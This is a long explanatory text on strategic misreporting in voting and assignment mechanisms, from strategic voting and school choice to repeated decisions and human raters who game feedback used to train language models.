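Much of the apparent disagreement about how common strategic voting is comes from measuring it as a share of different groups. If 10% of voters favour a candidate with no chance of winning, and 35% of those supporters vote for someone else, then 3.5% of all ballots are false. Earlier studies that compared people's votes with their stated preferences found that 3% to 17% of votes were false, which is not the share of voters who are strategic. Such surveys are also unreliable. Spenkuch cites Alvarez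 and Nagler's finding that survey design can change the estimate by a factor of seven.

Definitions don't explain the whole gap, since 35% and 63% to 85% are both estimates of how many voters would act strategically if they had reason to. The estimates also come from different countries and different methods. Kawai and Watanabe inferred preferences from plurality votes and each municipality's demographics, rather than comparing two votes by the same people. They looked for similar municipalities that voted differently because they were in different districts. For example, a liberal town in a conservative district might vote for a centrist, while a similar town in a liberal district votes for the liberal. Their estimate depends on how well the model predicts sincere votes.

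The share of people who would lie if it benefited them is more useful to a designer than the share of false ballots, because a new rule may give different people a reason to lie. But even a small share of false ballots can have large effects. In their 2010 draft, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4% to 5.5% of voters voted for someone other than their favourite, and that sincere voting would have given one party between 17 and 40 more seats out of 175.

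The German figure also counts against the argument that a small ε keeps people honest. German districts have roughly 150,000 voters each. With three candidates and no inside knowledge of the ballots, a voter in such a district can expect to gain at most about 0.002 of their stake from a tactical vote, according to Carroll's formula. Yet about a third of voters whose favourite had no chance cast a tactical vote. Either the drawbacks of lying matter less to them than even this small gain, or they don't weigh one against the other.

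The second explanation has some support. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) used German data to compare a model in which voters care only about changing the result with models in which they enjoy supporting their favourite. Neither approach explained the main patterns in the data, and voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. Someone who avoids "wasting" her vote out of habit may keep doing so even if the organiser reduces the possible gain from misreporting to almost nothing.

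### What strategic play cost students at Harvard

Researchers need both true and submitted preferences to measure the welfare lost to misreporting. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) uses both for about 900 students at Harvard Business School, who shared roughly 9,000 places in elective courses. The school surveyed the students' preferences before they submitted their official lists.

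The school used a draft in which a computer went through the students in random order, gave each one the highest course on her list that still had room, and reversed the order for the next round. Students can easily manipulate this draft. If Ana's favourite is a seminar that few others want, she should list a crowded course first and get the seminar in a later round. Budish and Cantillon found that 82% of students submitted lists consistent with the best strategic play.

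They then simulated the draft with honest lists, along with a strategyproof alternative called *random serial dictatorship*, in which students take turns in a random order and each chooses all their courses at once. Each student took ten courses, so the best possible average rank was 5.5.

| Rule and lists | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's courses |
|---|---|---|
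| Draft with honest lists | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft with strategic lists | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

Strategic play clearly harmed nearly half the students and clearly helped only 5%. Popular courses filled up faster, and some students missed a favourite because they had ranked it too low. The strategyproof rule, random serial dictatorship, was worse still, because students who choose early take their last few courses even if those are other students' favourites. Suppose Ana and Ben each take two of four courses. Ana ranks them a, b, c, d and Ben ranks them b, a, d, c. Under random serial dictatorship, whoever goes first takes both a and b, and the other gets neither. A draft in which both choose honestly gives each of them their first and third choices.

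Here, misreporting reduced welfare by less than a truthful rule would have. The published version (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) also proposes a new draft mechanism that reduces the damage from strategic play. Israel's medical internship market made a similar trade when it moved from a truthful rule to a more efficient one that is "almost" truthful (Rosenfeld and Hassidim, 2020, *Too smart for their own good*).

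The Harvard percentages don't apply to public decisions, where everyone gets the same outcome and nobody competes for seats. But the study shows that people may game a rule far more often than the die-rolling experiments suggest when they know which options are popular and have an obvious way to do it.

### When honest families pay

Even if few people lie, their gains may come at the expense of people who don't. The *Boston mechanism*, which assigned pupils to public schools in Boston and elsewhere, works in rounds. Each school fills its places from the families that list it first, and only then considers those that list it second.

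Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each, and Ana, Ben and Cleo all rank them a, b, c. Ben has priority at a, and Ana has priority over Cleo at b. If all three families are honest, Ben gets a, Ana gets b and Cleo gets c. But if Cleo's family lists b first, she gets it in the first round, before Ana's family has applied there. Ana then ends up at c despite her priority at b, because her family truthfully listed a first.

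Under *deferred acceptance*, schools assign places provisionally and can still give them to applicants with higher priority. Ana would then displace Cleo at b, so Cleo's family would gain nothing by lying. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez studied the Boston mechanism with both sophisticated and naive families. They proved that every sophisticated family does at least as well in the equilibrium that is best for sophisticated families as it does under deferred acceptance.

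In a simplified model, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues showed that strategic choice under the Boston mechanism can still raise average welfare by revealing how strongly families prefer particular schools. But an organiser who looks only at the average could approve a rule that takes places from families who lack the time or knowledge to choose strategically.

### Misreporting when honesty is best

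Making a rule strategyproof doesn't guarantee honest reports either. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, studied applicants who ranked positions under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for applicants. Some programmes offered the same position with and without funding. The funding had no conditions and was a mark of ability, so hardly anyone could have had a reason to refuse it. Yet a large fraction of these highly educated applicants ranked the unfunded position above the funded one, although the organisers had told them in several ways that honesty was best. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, says the applicants were applying to graduate psychology programmes in Israel.

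In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave an online matching task to 1,714 medical students. The students had just taken part in the real system that assigns new doctors to hospitals, which works in a similar way to the task. In the task, 23% misreported their preferences even though they could only lose money by doing so.

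*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, links such errors to lower cognitive ability and to the expectation of stronger competition. Hassidim and colleagues also found more misreporting among weaker applicants. Some of these errors may do little harm, because an applicant who is almost certain to be refused funding loses almost nothing by ranking it too low. But an analyst who assumes the lists are truthful will conclude that these applicants don't want funding.

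Shengwu Li proposed rules that make it easier for people to see that honesty is best. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if, whenever a participant might depart from honesty, the worst result she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. Suppose Ben values a painting at $40 in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains. At $30, he can't lose by staying in, since he can still leave at $40, and he gains nothing by leaving. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding $40 is also optimal, but Ben has to reason through the possible rival bids to see why.

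Li tested this with groups in which people took turns choosing prizes. When people submitted rankings in advance, 36% of the groups ended up with a different result from the one honest choices would have produced, compared with 7% when people picked a prize on their turn.

Random dictatorship can benefit from the same change if the organiser draws the participant first and then asks her to choose. A hybrid can't use this version, because its coin toss must come after the reports. The idea also helps less when several people share control over one outcome. Even a majority vote between two options fails Li's test, because someone who votes honestly may still lose, while someone who votes against her own preference may still see her favourite win. Few people find such a vote confusing, so the test excludes some rules that are simple enough in practice.

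### Choosing a value for ε

An organiser can estimate how large a gain it takes for people to lie by running a pilot modelled on the Harvard study. She asks people for their preferences in a survey that doesn't affect any decision. She then has them make small real decisions in which lying would bring gains of different sizes, and records how many people lie at each size. For comparison, she has some participants use a strategyproof rule. If 23% misreport under that rule and 30% under the one she is considering, the chance to gain by lying accounts for only about seven percentage points. Reducing ε won't remove the other 23 points, but clearer instructions might.

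The designer should base ε on the people for whom lying costs the least relative to their stakes, not on the average person. The table shows a hypothetical vote by 10,000 people on a zoning plan, in which lying costs each person the equivalent of $20.

| Group | Number | Value of best option over worst | Cost of lying as a share of stake | Largest gain at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 9,950 | $200 | 0.1 | $10 |
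| Shop owners | 40 | $5,000 | 0.004 | $250 |
| Developers | 10 | $1,000,000 | 0.00002 | $50,000 |

An ε of 0.05 is well below the average cost of almost 0.1, but it keeps only the residents honest, and everyone with a lot at stake can gain by lying. Keeping the shop owners honest requires an ε of at most 0.004, and keeping the developers honest requires at most 0.00002, which would make almost any rule useless.

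The organiser can instead accept that the developers may lie and choose a rule that limits the damage. In a group of this size, the exponential mechanism with η = 0.01 keeps anyone's gain below about 0.0025, which is low enough for the shop owners. Ten false ballots leave each option with at least e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its original chance of winning, so they lower expected welfare by less than 10%. That guarantee becomes worthless if the developers persuade 500 residents to copy their ballots, so the organiser also needs to know whether those with the most at stake can influence how others vote.

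A pilot will probably miss the ten developers, since a random sample of 300 people has about a 74% chance of including none of them. Any it does include may behave honestly when the pilot offers them only $20. The organiser should instead look for such people by working out who stands to gain or lose most from each option.

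## Asking the same people again and again

A town council that votes every month, or a company that asks the same raters for feedback every week, gives each participant many chances to lie. Limiting what she can gain by lying in one round may not keep her honest over the whole series.

Suppose a lie gains Cleo 0.01 in each round. If she has to spend effort worth 0.05 once to learn how to lie profitably, she breaks even after five rounds and is 0.15 ahead after twenty. If instead each lie costs her 0.02, because she dislikes lying or has to study the other votes afresh each time, she loses 0.01 whenever she lies, however many rounds there are. Lying in all of T rounds pays if

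T × (gain per round − cost per lie) > one-off cost.

An organiser who relies on the effort of learning to deter misreporting therefore needs a much smaller ε for a long series. If the organiser relies on people's dislike of lying instead, the smaller ε is needed only if that dislike wears off.

Cleo can find a profitable lie without understanding the rule, by trying out habits, such as always ranking the strongest rival last, and keeping the ones that work. Research on repeated auctions models such people as *no-regret learners*. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) defines a bidder's regret as the gap between her total utility and what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have given her. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so if some fixed habit of lying would gain her 0.01 a round, her average gain eventually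 comes close to that or exceeds it.

This is harder when the questions change. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), which studies people who adapt to an automated classifier, points out that the usual measures of regret assume that the same actions are available in every round. A voter who faces new options each month can't learn to "vote for b", though she can still learn a general habit.

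### Reports that change later rounds

If no round affects another, nobody can gain more than Tε by misreporting over T rounds. But a report can also affect later rounds. If the organiser drops options that get few votes, a participant may support a weak rival now so that their favourite faces it in the next round. Other participants may also react to a report. For example, Ana might vote for a pool she doesn't want because Ben has promised to vote for her library next month. Ana gains by misreporting even though each vote is a majority decision between two options, which is strategyproof on its own.

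The rule may also depend on earlier results. Groups that decide repeatedly often want everyone to get their way sometimes, so researchers have designed rules that give more weight to people who have lost before. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) shows how this can reward lying. In its example, five friends choose a restaurant two weeks in a row and count only the votes of people who haven't yet had a restaurant they like.

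| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | pizza | pizza | pizza | curry | noodles | pizza |
| Week 2 | pizza | pizza | curry | curry | noodles | noodles, on a tie-break |

In week 2, only Dan's and Eve's votes count. If Cleo had asked for sushi in week 1, pizza would still have won, but her vote would have counted in week 2 and curry would have won. She would have liked both dinners instead of one.

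Nobody can gain within a single week by lying, because earlier weeks have already fixed the weights and a false vote can only help a restaurant the voter doesn't like. Borodin and Lueger proved that this holds for every rule that adds up weights in this way and changes them after each result. They call such rules *online strategyproof*. This property is enough to remove the incentive to lie if people care only about the current round or can't predict later ones.

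Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call Cleo's trick *free-riding*. They studied two broad families of rules for deciding several issues and found that the only rule immune to it is the one that picks the option with the most approvals on each issue, regardless of who has lost before. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, similarly found that a rule that maximises total satisfaction over a series of decisions is strategyproof, but every deterministic rule that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off voter can fail even a very weak version of strategyproofness.

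However, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riding can leave the liar worse off when a group decides the issues in sequence. Her extra weight may win her one round and change everyone else's weights in later rounds. Working out whether free-riding will help her is computationally hard and requires knowing everyone's preferences on all the issues. In simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant.

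Some rules guarantee that a like-minded group gets its way in a share of rounds that reflects its size, but Borodin and Lueger proved that one liar can, in principle, reduce what such a group gets by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. They also showed that the Serial Dictator rule is strategyproof over the whole series and leaves such a group at most a constant number of rounds short of its share. Participants take turns deciding, so a third of them decide about a third of the rounds, and each person's report matters only on her own turn. Like random dictatorship, though, Serial Dictator never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

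### Making strong claims scarce

Repetition can also help an organiser. In a single vote, she can't usefully ask people how strongly they feel, because everyone would claim to feel strongly. Over several votes, she can limit how often each person may make that claim.

Suppose Ana wants a pool and a library, and Ben opposes both. Getting the pool is worth 2 to Ana, and getting the library is worth 1. If they vote on each separately, both votes tie, and settling them by coin toss gives Ana 1.5 on average. Now suppose each must mark exactly one decision as important, and whoever marks a decision wins it unless the other marks it too. The table shows what Ana can expect.

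| | Ben marks the pool | Ben marks the library | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana marks the pool, honestly | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Ana marks the library | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Ana does better by being honest whichever decision Ben marks. If they could mark as many decisions as they liked, both would mark all of them and Ana would be back at 1.5.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a general method. The organiser must know how often each participant holds each possible preference. She then takes K similar decisions and does the following:

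1. She tells each participant how many times to report each preference, so that the reports match the expected frequencies.
2. Each participant allocates those reports among the K decisions.
3. The organiser applies the rule she would like to use to each decision, as if the reports were true.

In one example, Ana and another person choose between a and b, and each person's preference for b over a is equally likely to be worth −2, −1, 1 or 2. With 100 decisions, each person must report each number 25 times. If Ana lies, she can only move a strong claim from a decision she cares about more to one she cares about less, because the number of strong claims she makes is fixed.

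Linking brings a modest gain in this example. A simple vote, with ties broken by coin toss, already achieves six-sevenths of the improvement over random choice that would come from always choosing the option with the higher total value. Linking can recover almost all of the remaining seventh.

Ana may have to lie sometimes, because her true preferences won't match the quota exactly. If she strongly favours b on 28 decisions, she must report something else on three of them. If she lies only when necessary, she lies on about 7% of 100 decisions and 0.7% of 10,000. The share of forced lies over K decisions is of order 1/√K. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original bound on how often participants lie, but the share of lies still approaches zero as K grows.

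Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as K grows, a participant who reports as truthfully as her quota allows is guaranteed almost the utility she would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do, and that the gains available to coalitions vanish. The result covers any target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility without lowering anyone else's. With more than two participants, the organiser also has to check whether some people's reports are suspiciously correlated, and replace those reports with random ones.

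The method depends heavily on its assumptions. If Ana feels strongly about 70% of decisions and the organiser lets her say so on only 50%, she has to lie on at least 20% of them, and adding more decisions won't help. Her preferences on each decision must also be independent of her preferences on the others and of other people's preferences. If she knows that Ben wants the pool too, the pool will go ahead anyway, so she should mark the library even though she cares about it less.

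Participants can use up their quotas over months or years, but the guarantee then requires them to be patient. Someone who cares mostly about this month will use her strong claims now.

### Storable votes

Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler way to limit claims of strong preference, which doesn't require the organiser to know how often people feel strongly. Under *storable votes*, each committee member gets a fixed budget of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A member who cares little about today's decision can cast one vote and save the rest.

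Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested whether people can use this system well. In theory, members should cast more votes when they care more, which typically raises welfare above that of ordinary majority voting, but the exact number to cast is difficult to calculate. Participants did spend more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, though not in the numbers that theory recommends. The benefit to the group was still very close to the theoretical prediction. Casella and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the game may have little practical importance.

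Encouragingly, this suggests that a rough sense of priorities is enough. But the system still isn't strategyproof, because no particular number of votes is the honest one, so every participant has to think strategically. Good average results can also hide losses for a member who uses all her votes at the first meeting. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) contrasts storable votes with rules that adjust weights automatically, which should produce fair results without any strategy. As Cleo's dinners show, people can still be tempted to misreport under those rules.

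### Revising votes after seeing the tally

The same people may also vote repeatedly on a single decision. In *iterative voting*, participants see the tally, may change their votes, and repeat this until nobody wants to change their vote. Scheduling polls such as Doodle work roughly like this, since people can see what others have chosen.

Suppose nine people vote by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. The example comes from Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*.

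| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, c, b |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 3 | c, b, a |

Each option has three votes, so a wins on the tie-break. One of the two people who rank b, c, a then switches to c, which takes the lead. The person who ranks b, a, c switches to a, which ties with c and wins the tie-break. The last supporter of b switches to c, and c wins five votes to four. Nobody can now get a result they prefer by changing their own vote. If second choices are worth 0.5, welfare has risen from 0.39 to 0.61. If a supporter of c had switched first, b would have won, with a welfare of 0.5.

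Under plurality, this process always ends if people start with honest votes, change one at a time and always make the change that is best for them right now. It may never end if people change simultaneously, accept any improvement instead of the best one, or have votes of different weight. Among the other rules that give points for each rank, only veto is certain to bring the process to an end. Researchers have found endless cycles under the Borda count, Copeland and maximin.

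Voters often change their votes at the same time, because they all see the same poll. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, assume that each voter picks her best response while allowing for a tiny chance that any other voter will switch. If everyone starts by voting honestly and the runner-up leads every lower option by at least four votes, the vote settles after one round of changes, with everyone supporting whichever of the two leaders she prefers. With three options, a lead of two votes is enough.

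In closer contests, repeated polls may not settle. Supporters of a trailing option can desert it just as other people move to it, so neither group expects the next result. Weigel and colleagues found cycles in which the winner keeps alternating, and one with 33 voters and three options in which the tally repeats every seven rounds. If preferences are random, such near ties become rare in large groups, with a probability of order 1/√N for N voters.

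Whether voters eventually stop changing their votes also depends on how they treat an uncertain poll. According to *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026), they always stop if they are sufficiently pessimistic about what the true tally might be, but may cycle forever if they give equal weight to every tally within one vote of the published one.

Iterative plurality can settle on a poor result. The final winner is the first choice of at most one fewer voter than the honest winner, but it may be much worse by other measures. Kavner and Xia proved that in a large group with m options, welfare can fall by nearly (u − v)/m, where u and v are the values of a second and a last choice. With three options, u = 0.9 and v = 0, the loss is almost 0.3.

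The average gain they found when all rankings are equally likely comes from near ties between two options. Supporters of the other options then choose between those two, so the one that would win a head-to-head vote wins. But Kavner and Xia (2024) showed in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* that this gain depends on voters' preferences. In one of their cases, somewhat more than 40% of people are likely to rank a, b, c and equally many b, c, a, while the rest prefer c. Revising votes then lowers expected welfare if the number of voters is even and raises it if the number is odd. Either way, the change in total utility stays roughly constant as the group grows, so the change per person shrinks towards zero. They describe earlier experiments with people and simulated voters as inconclusive.

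These welfare results assume that people vote honestly in the first round. If people know they can revise their votes later, they have a reason to misreport at first to influence what others do. Iterative voting also does little for people who vote honestly once and don't return to revise their votes.

### Weights that reward accuracy

An organiser who asks the same people repeatedly, and can check their reports against later events, can give them a reason to be honest. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply this to the people who rate a language model's responses while a company is still improving it.

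In each round, the system shows the raters pairs of responses, and each rater reports a probability between 0 and 1 that the first response is the preferred one. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and uses it to update the model. The company then releases the model, observes which response its customers preferred, and records this as 1 or 0. Everyone starts with the same weight, which changes after each round:

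new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between a rater's report and the recorded preference, and α controls how fast weights fall. All weights fall over time, but accurate raters' weights fall more slowly, so their share of the total rises.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a rater believes that the first response is preferred with probability q, but reports r. Her expected squared error is

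(r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when r = q. If q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21, and exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. By the end, a rater who exaggerated like this in every round could expect about a third of the weight she would have had by being honest.

Hao and Duan also compare the system's total squared error with that of the best single rater, whom nobody can identify in advance. They prove that the excess grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so the excess per round approaches zero. With a plain average, the excess can keep growing in proportion to T, because bad raters never lose influence.

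The median does badly in their model too, and raters no longer report honestly under it. This differs from the result for the library board because the participants want different things. Board members want the budget to be close to their own figure, whereas Hao and Duan's raters want their own report to be selected, so in equilibrium they all report the same arbitrary number.

The guarantee's main weakness is its assumption that raters care only about their total weight over the series and not about what the model ends up doing. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes instead that raters want to influence the final model, and calls this a better reflection of real behaviour. A rater who cares about the model has no reason to protect her weight in the last round. Suppose she believes 0.7, the only other rater reports 0.3, and they have equal weight. An honest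 report produces an average of 0.5, but reporting 1 raises it to 0.65, much closer to her 0.7. She could also build up weight on questions she doesn't care about and use it on those she does. Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the recorded answers at random, so their simulations can't show how real raters would behave.

A more basic objection is that when a question has no correct answer, accuracy means agreement with the majority. Suppose 80% of customers prefer short answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. A majority rater who reports 1 for the short answer has an expected error of 0.2, while a minority rater who sincerely reports 0 has an expected error of 0.8. With α = 0.12, the minority rater can expect only a tenth of the majority rater's weight after 30 rounds. She could protect her weight by reporting 0.8, the share of customers who prefer short answers, but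 the feedback would still lack her own view.

Weighting raters by accuracy is reasonable if their job is to predict what most customers will choose. If the organiser wants to know what different people value, she should ask for predictions and preferences separately and weight only the predictions by accuracy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, in which payments can elicit honest subjective judgements when nobody can immediately observe the truth. However, some of these methods pay people when their answers agree, and a simple payment for agreement gives a rater with a minority view a reason to hide it.

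### Running a series of decisions

Publishing full counts between rounds makes profitable lies easier to find. An organiser can announce only the winner after each round and publish the counts when the series ends, so people can still check them. This works badly if the counts are likely to leak, because a few insiders then have an advantage that publication would have given to everyone. A compromise is to publish the counts between rounds with noise added, as in differential privacy.

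If participants may revise their votes, the organiser should let them do so one at a time or fix the number of revisions in advance. When the runner-up is clearly ahead of third place, a single simultaneous revision amounts to a runoff between the two leaders. The organiser could hold a runoff instead, so that people don't have to work out a tactical vote.

Rotating participants stops them from practising lies, building up weight or trading votes over many rounds. But a smaller panel gives each member more influence. Suppose 10,000 people approve options in 20 votes under the exponential mechanism with η = 0.01. Nobody can gain more than about 0.0025 per vote by lying, or 0.05 in total. If a different panel of 500 takes each vote instead, η has to be about 0.2 for similar accuracy, and each person can gain up to 0.05 in her only vote. The maximum total gain is the same, but it now comes from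 one lie instead of 20. Someone who lies only when a lie gains her more than 0.02 would never lie in the large group, but might on the panel. Rotation is therefore useful against people who need time to learn, but counterproductive if people are honest because they dislike lying.

If the rounds don't affect one another, the organiser can set a limit on the total gain from misreporting and divide it among the rounds. A limit of 0.05 over 20 equally important votes allows an ε of 0.0025 in each. If some votes matter more than others, she should first convert the gains into a common unit.

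When the decisions are alike, dividing the total limit on ε evenly between them is at least as good as any other split, because the first increase in ε reduces the loss most. Suppose three people make two decisions, both aimed at avoiding last choices, with a total limit of 2/21. Allowing 1/21 for each decision gives a combined loss of about 0.32, while using the whole limit on one and a strategyproof rule for the other gives 0.36.

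If earlier reports affect later weights or options, the limits on how much someone can gain by lying in each round no longer add up to a limit for the whole series. The organiser then has to treat the series as one large decision and search for lies that span several rounds, like Cleo's request for sushi.

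## Combining raters' feedback when a model is trained

Companies that train language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. The company uses these labels to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. Under the usual formula, Bradley–Terry, a response that scores g higher than another is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 73% for g = 1 and 95% for g = 3. The company then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. The way the adjusted model chooses responses is called its *policy*.

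Training a model on raters' feedback is a group decision in which the raters are the participants, their labels are the reports and the policy is the outcome. Many hired raters have little reason to lie, because they may never use the model. But if a company recruits patients, employees or campaigners so that the model reflects their values, they may care a great deal about the result.

### Exaggerating on a feature nobody cares about

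In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each response by its *features*, such as accuracy or length. Each rater has a weight for each feature, and her reward from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. She can lie by labelling comparisons as if she had different weights.

They show that a single liar can ruin the result if the company estimates each rater's weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward. The table gives a simplified version of their example with eleven raters.

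| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (each of ten raters values a point at 0.1) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mentions of Ana's product (Ana values a point at 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bullet points (nobody cares) | 0 | 1 |
| True total reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total if Ana pretends to value only bullet points, at 1 per point | 0.9 | 1 |

Ana tells this lie by always labeling the response with more bullet points as better. The company then chooses b, so Ana gains 0.1 in utility and the other ten raters lose all of theirs.

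The lie works partly because Ana's claim counts as much as the preferences of the other ten raters combined. If the company rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, response a would have a total of 9 and Ana couldn't overturn it.

Rescaling doesn't stop every lie, though. Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about caution, each with a weight of 1. Response a has half a point of each, and response b has three-quarters of a point of detail and no caution. If both report honestly, the totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b. If Ana pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, her rescaled weights are 0.71 and −0.71. The totals become 0.5 for a and 0.53 for b, so b is chosen and her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

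### Whether the 1/k bound covers lotteries

A strategyproof method would remove these temptations, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that with k raters it may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. In the abstract of the published version of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they make this claim about any strategyproof algorithm, which would include randomised ones.

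For methods that don't use chance, the bound follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three policies can win, a strategyproof method must always choose the favourite policy of one fixed rater. Suppose there are ten raters, and this rater's favourite is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while her second choice is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The method chooses her favourite, which gives a total welfare of about 1, when her second choice would have given nearly 10.

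The preprint's proof for randomised policies has a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options, but Gibbard's 1977 theorem also allows other rules that respond to only one participant, such as the earlier coin toss between her top two options. The proof uses a profile like the earlier one with ten people, in which each rater has a different favourite and all share a second choice worth almost as much. On this profile, the coin toss achieves more than half of the best welfare rather than a tenth.

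A larger example repairs the proof for methods that use only rankings. Each of the ten raters has 99 private favourites, all worth nearly 1 to her and nothing to the others, and every rater ranks the shared compromise 100th. By the earlier argument about distortion, the compromise can't have a better chance of winning than any of the 99 options above it on a ballot, so it wins at most 1% of the time. The expected total is therefore at most about 1.09, out of a possible total of nearly 10. Adding more private favourites brings this bound as close to 1 as one likes.

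This repair needs far more options than raters, because choosing at random among m options already guarantees 1/m of the best welfare. Language models can easily meet this requirement, since they can produce a practically unlimited number of responses.

The repair also doesn't cover lotteries that use the strength of raters' preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof lotteries for participants who maximise expected utility. So the bound of 1/k holds for deterministic methods and for lotteries over rankings, but these arguments don't show whether a lottery that uses preference strength could do better.

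### Taking the median of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that allows a small incentive to lie, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights by finding the ones that make her labels most likely.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Each rater's true weights may lie anywhere within her margin, so this produces a range of possible medians.
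4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable medians in that range.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantees depend on the *hyperrectangle assumption* that the company can set each feature of the policy's responses independently, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. With perfect estimates, the best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. For an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. Only the sign of Ana's weight matters, so she can't gain by exaggerating, and reporting the wrong sign can only move the feature away from what she wants.

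The assumption fails when features compete. Suppose a short answer has room for a worked example or a list of sources, but not both.

| | Value of an example | Value of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The method chooses sources. If Ana claims to value an example at 0.8, the example's median rises to 0.8 and the method chooses it instead. She gains 0.1, while the total falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The same can happen with any features that compete for space or conflict, such as thoroughness and brevity, so a company would have to check for such features before relying on the guarantee.

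Even when the assumption holds, imperfect estimates give raters some reason to lie. Suppose the company estimates that Ana's weight for humour lies between 0.4 and 0.8, Ben's between −0.1 and 0.3, and Cleo's between −0.6 and −0.2. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the pessimistic choice is a neutral amount of humour. If Ben likes humour slightly, he can exaggerate until the company's whole estimated range for him is above zero, and the method will choose as much humour as possible.

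Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any such lie is at most

C · κ · √[(d + ln(k/α))/n],

where n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, d is the number of features and α is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coverage term κ is large if the company could end up with a policy whose features the rater's comparisons hardly tested. Guarantees for this kind of training usually require good coverage of only the best policy. This one requires coverage of every possible policy, because the other raters' reports could lead to any of them.

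Labelling four times as many comparisons halves the bound. But C can be very large because it includes the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 5, that factor is about 150. The bound therefore shows how quickly the incentive to lie shrinks, but it doesn't give the organiser a usable value of ε.

The upper bound on welfare loss has two parts. The part due to estimation error is proportional to k/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. If the number of raters doubles, keeping this part constant requires four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

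The other part comes from using medians instead of means. According to the proof, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but this holds only if the median and mean agree in large groups. Suppose 60% of raters give humour a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.2, however many raters there are. Like any majority vote, the method ignores how strongly the minority feels, so it makes the model as humorous as possible, although making it as humourless as possible would maximise welfare.

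This also means that lies like Ben's can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggerating a weight without changing its sign can't do so, because it only helps the method find the correct sign. That assumes the sign most raters favour is also the better one for the group. If Cleo hated humour enough to outweigh the other two, Ben's exaggeration would do harm.

### Describing a model by its impact

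Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but they leave aside the problem of estimating the weights. They describe a model by what it does for people on average. Each *deployment query* is a choice between two responses, and p is the probability that the model picks the first. The model's *impact* is a list with one number for each feature:

the average, over all queries, of (p − 1/2) · (feature in the first response − feature in the second).

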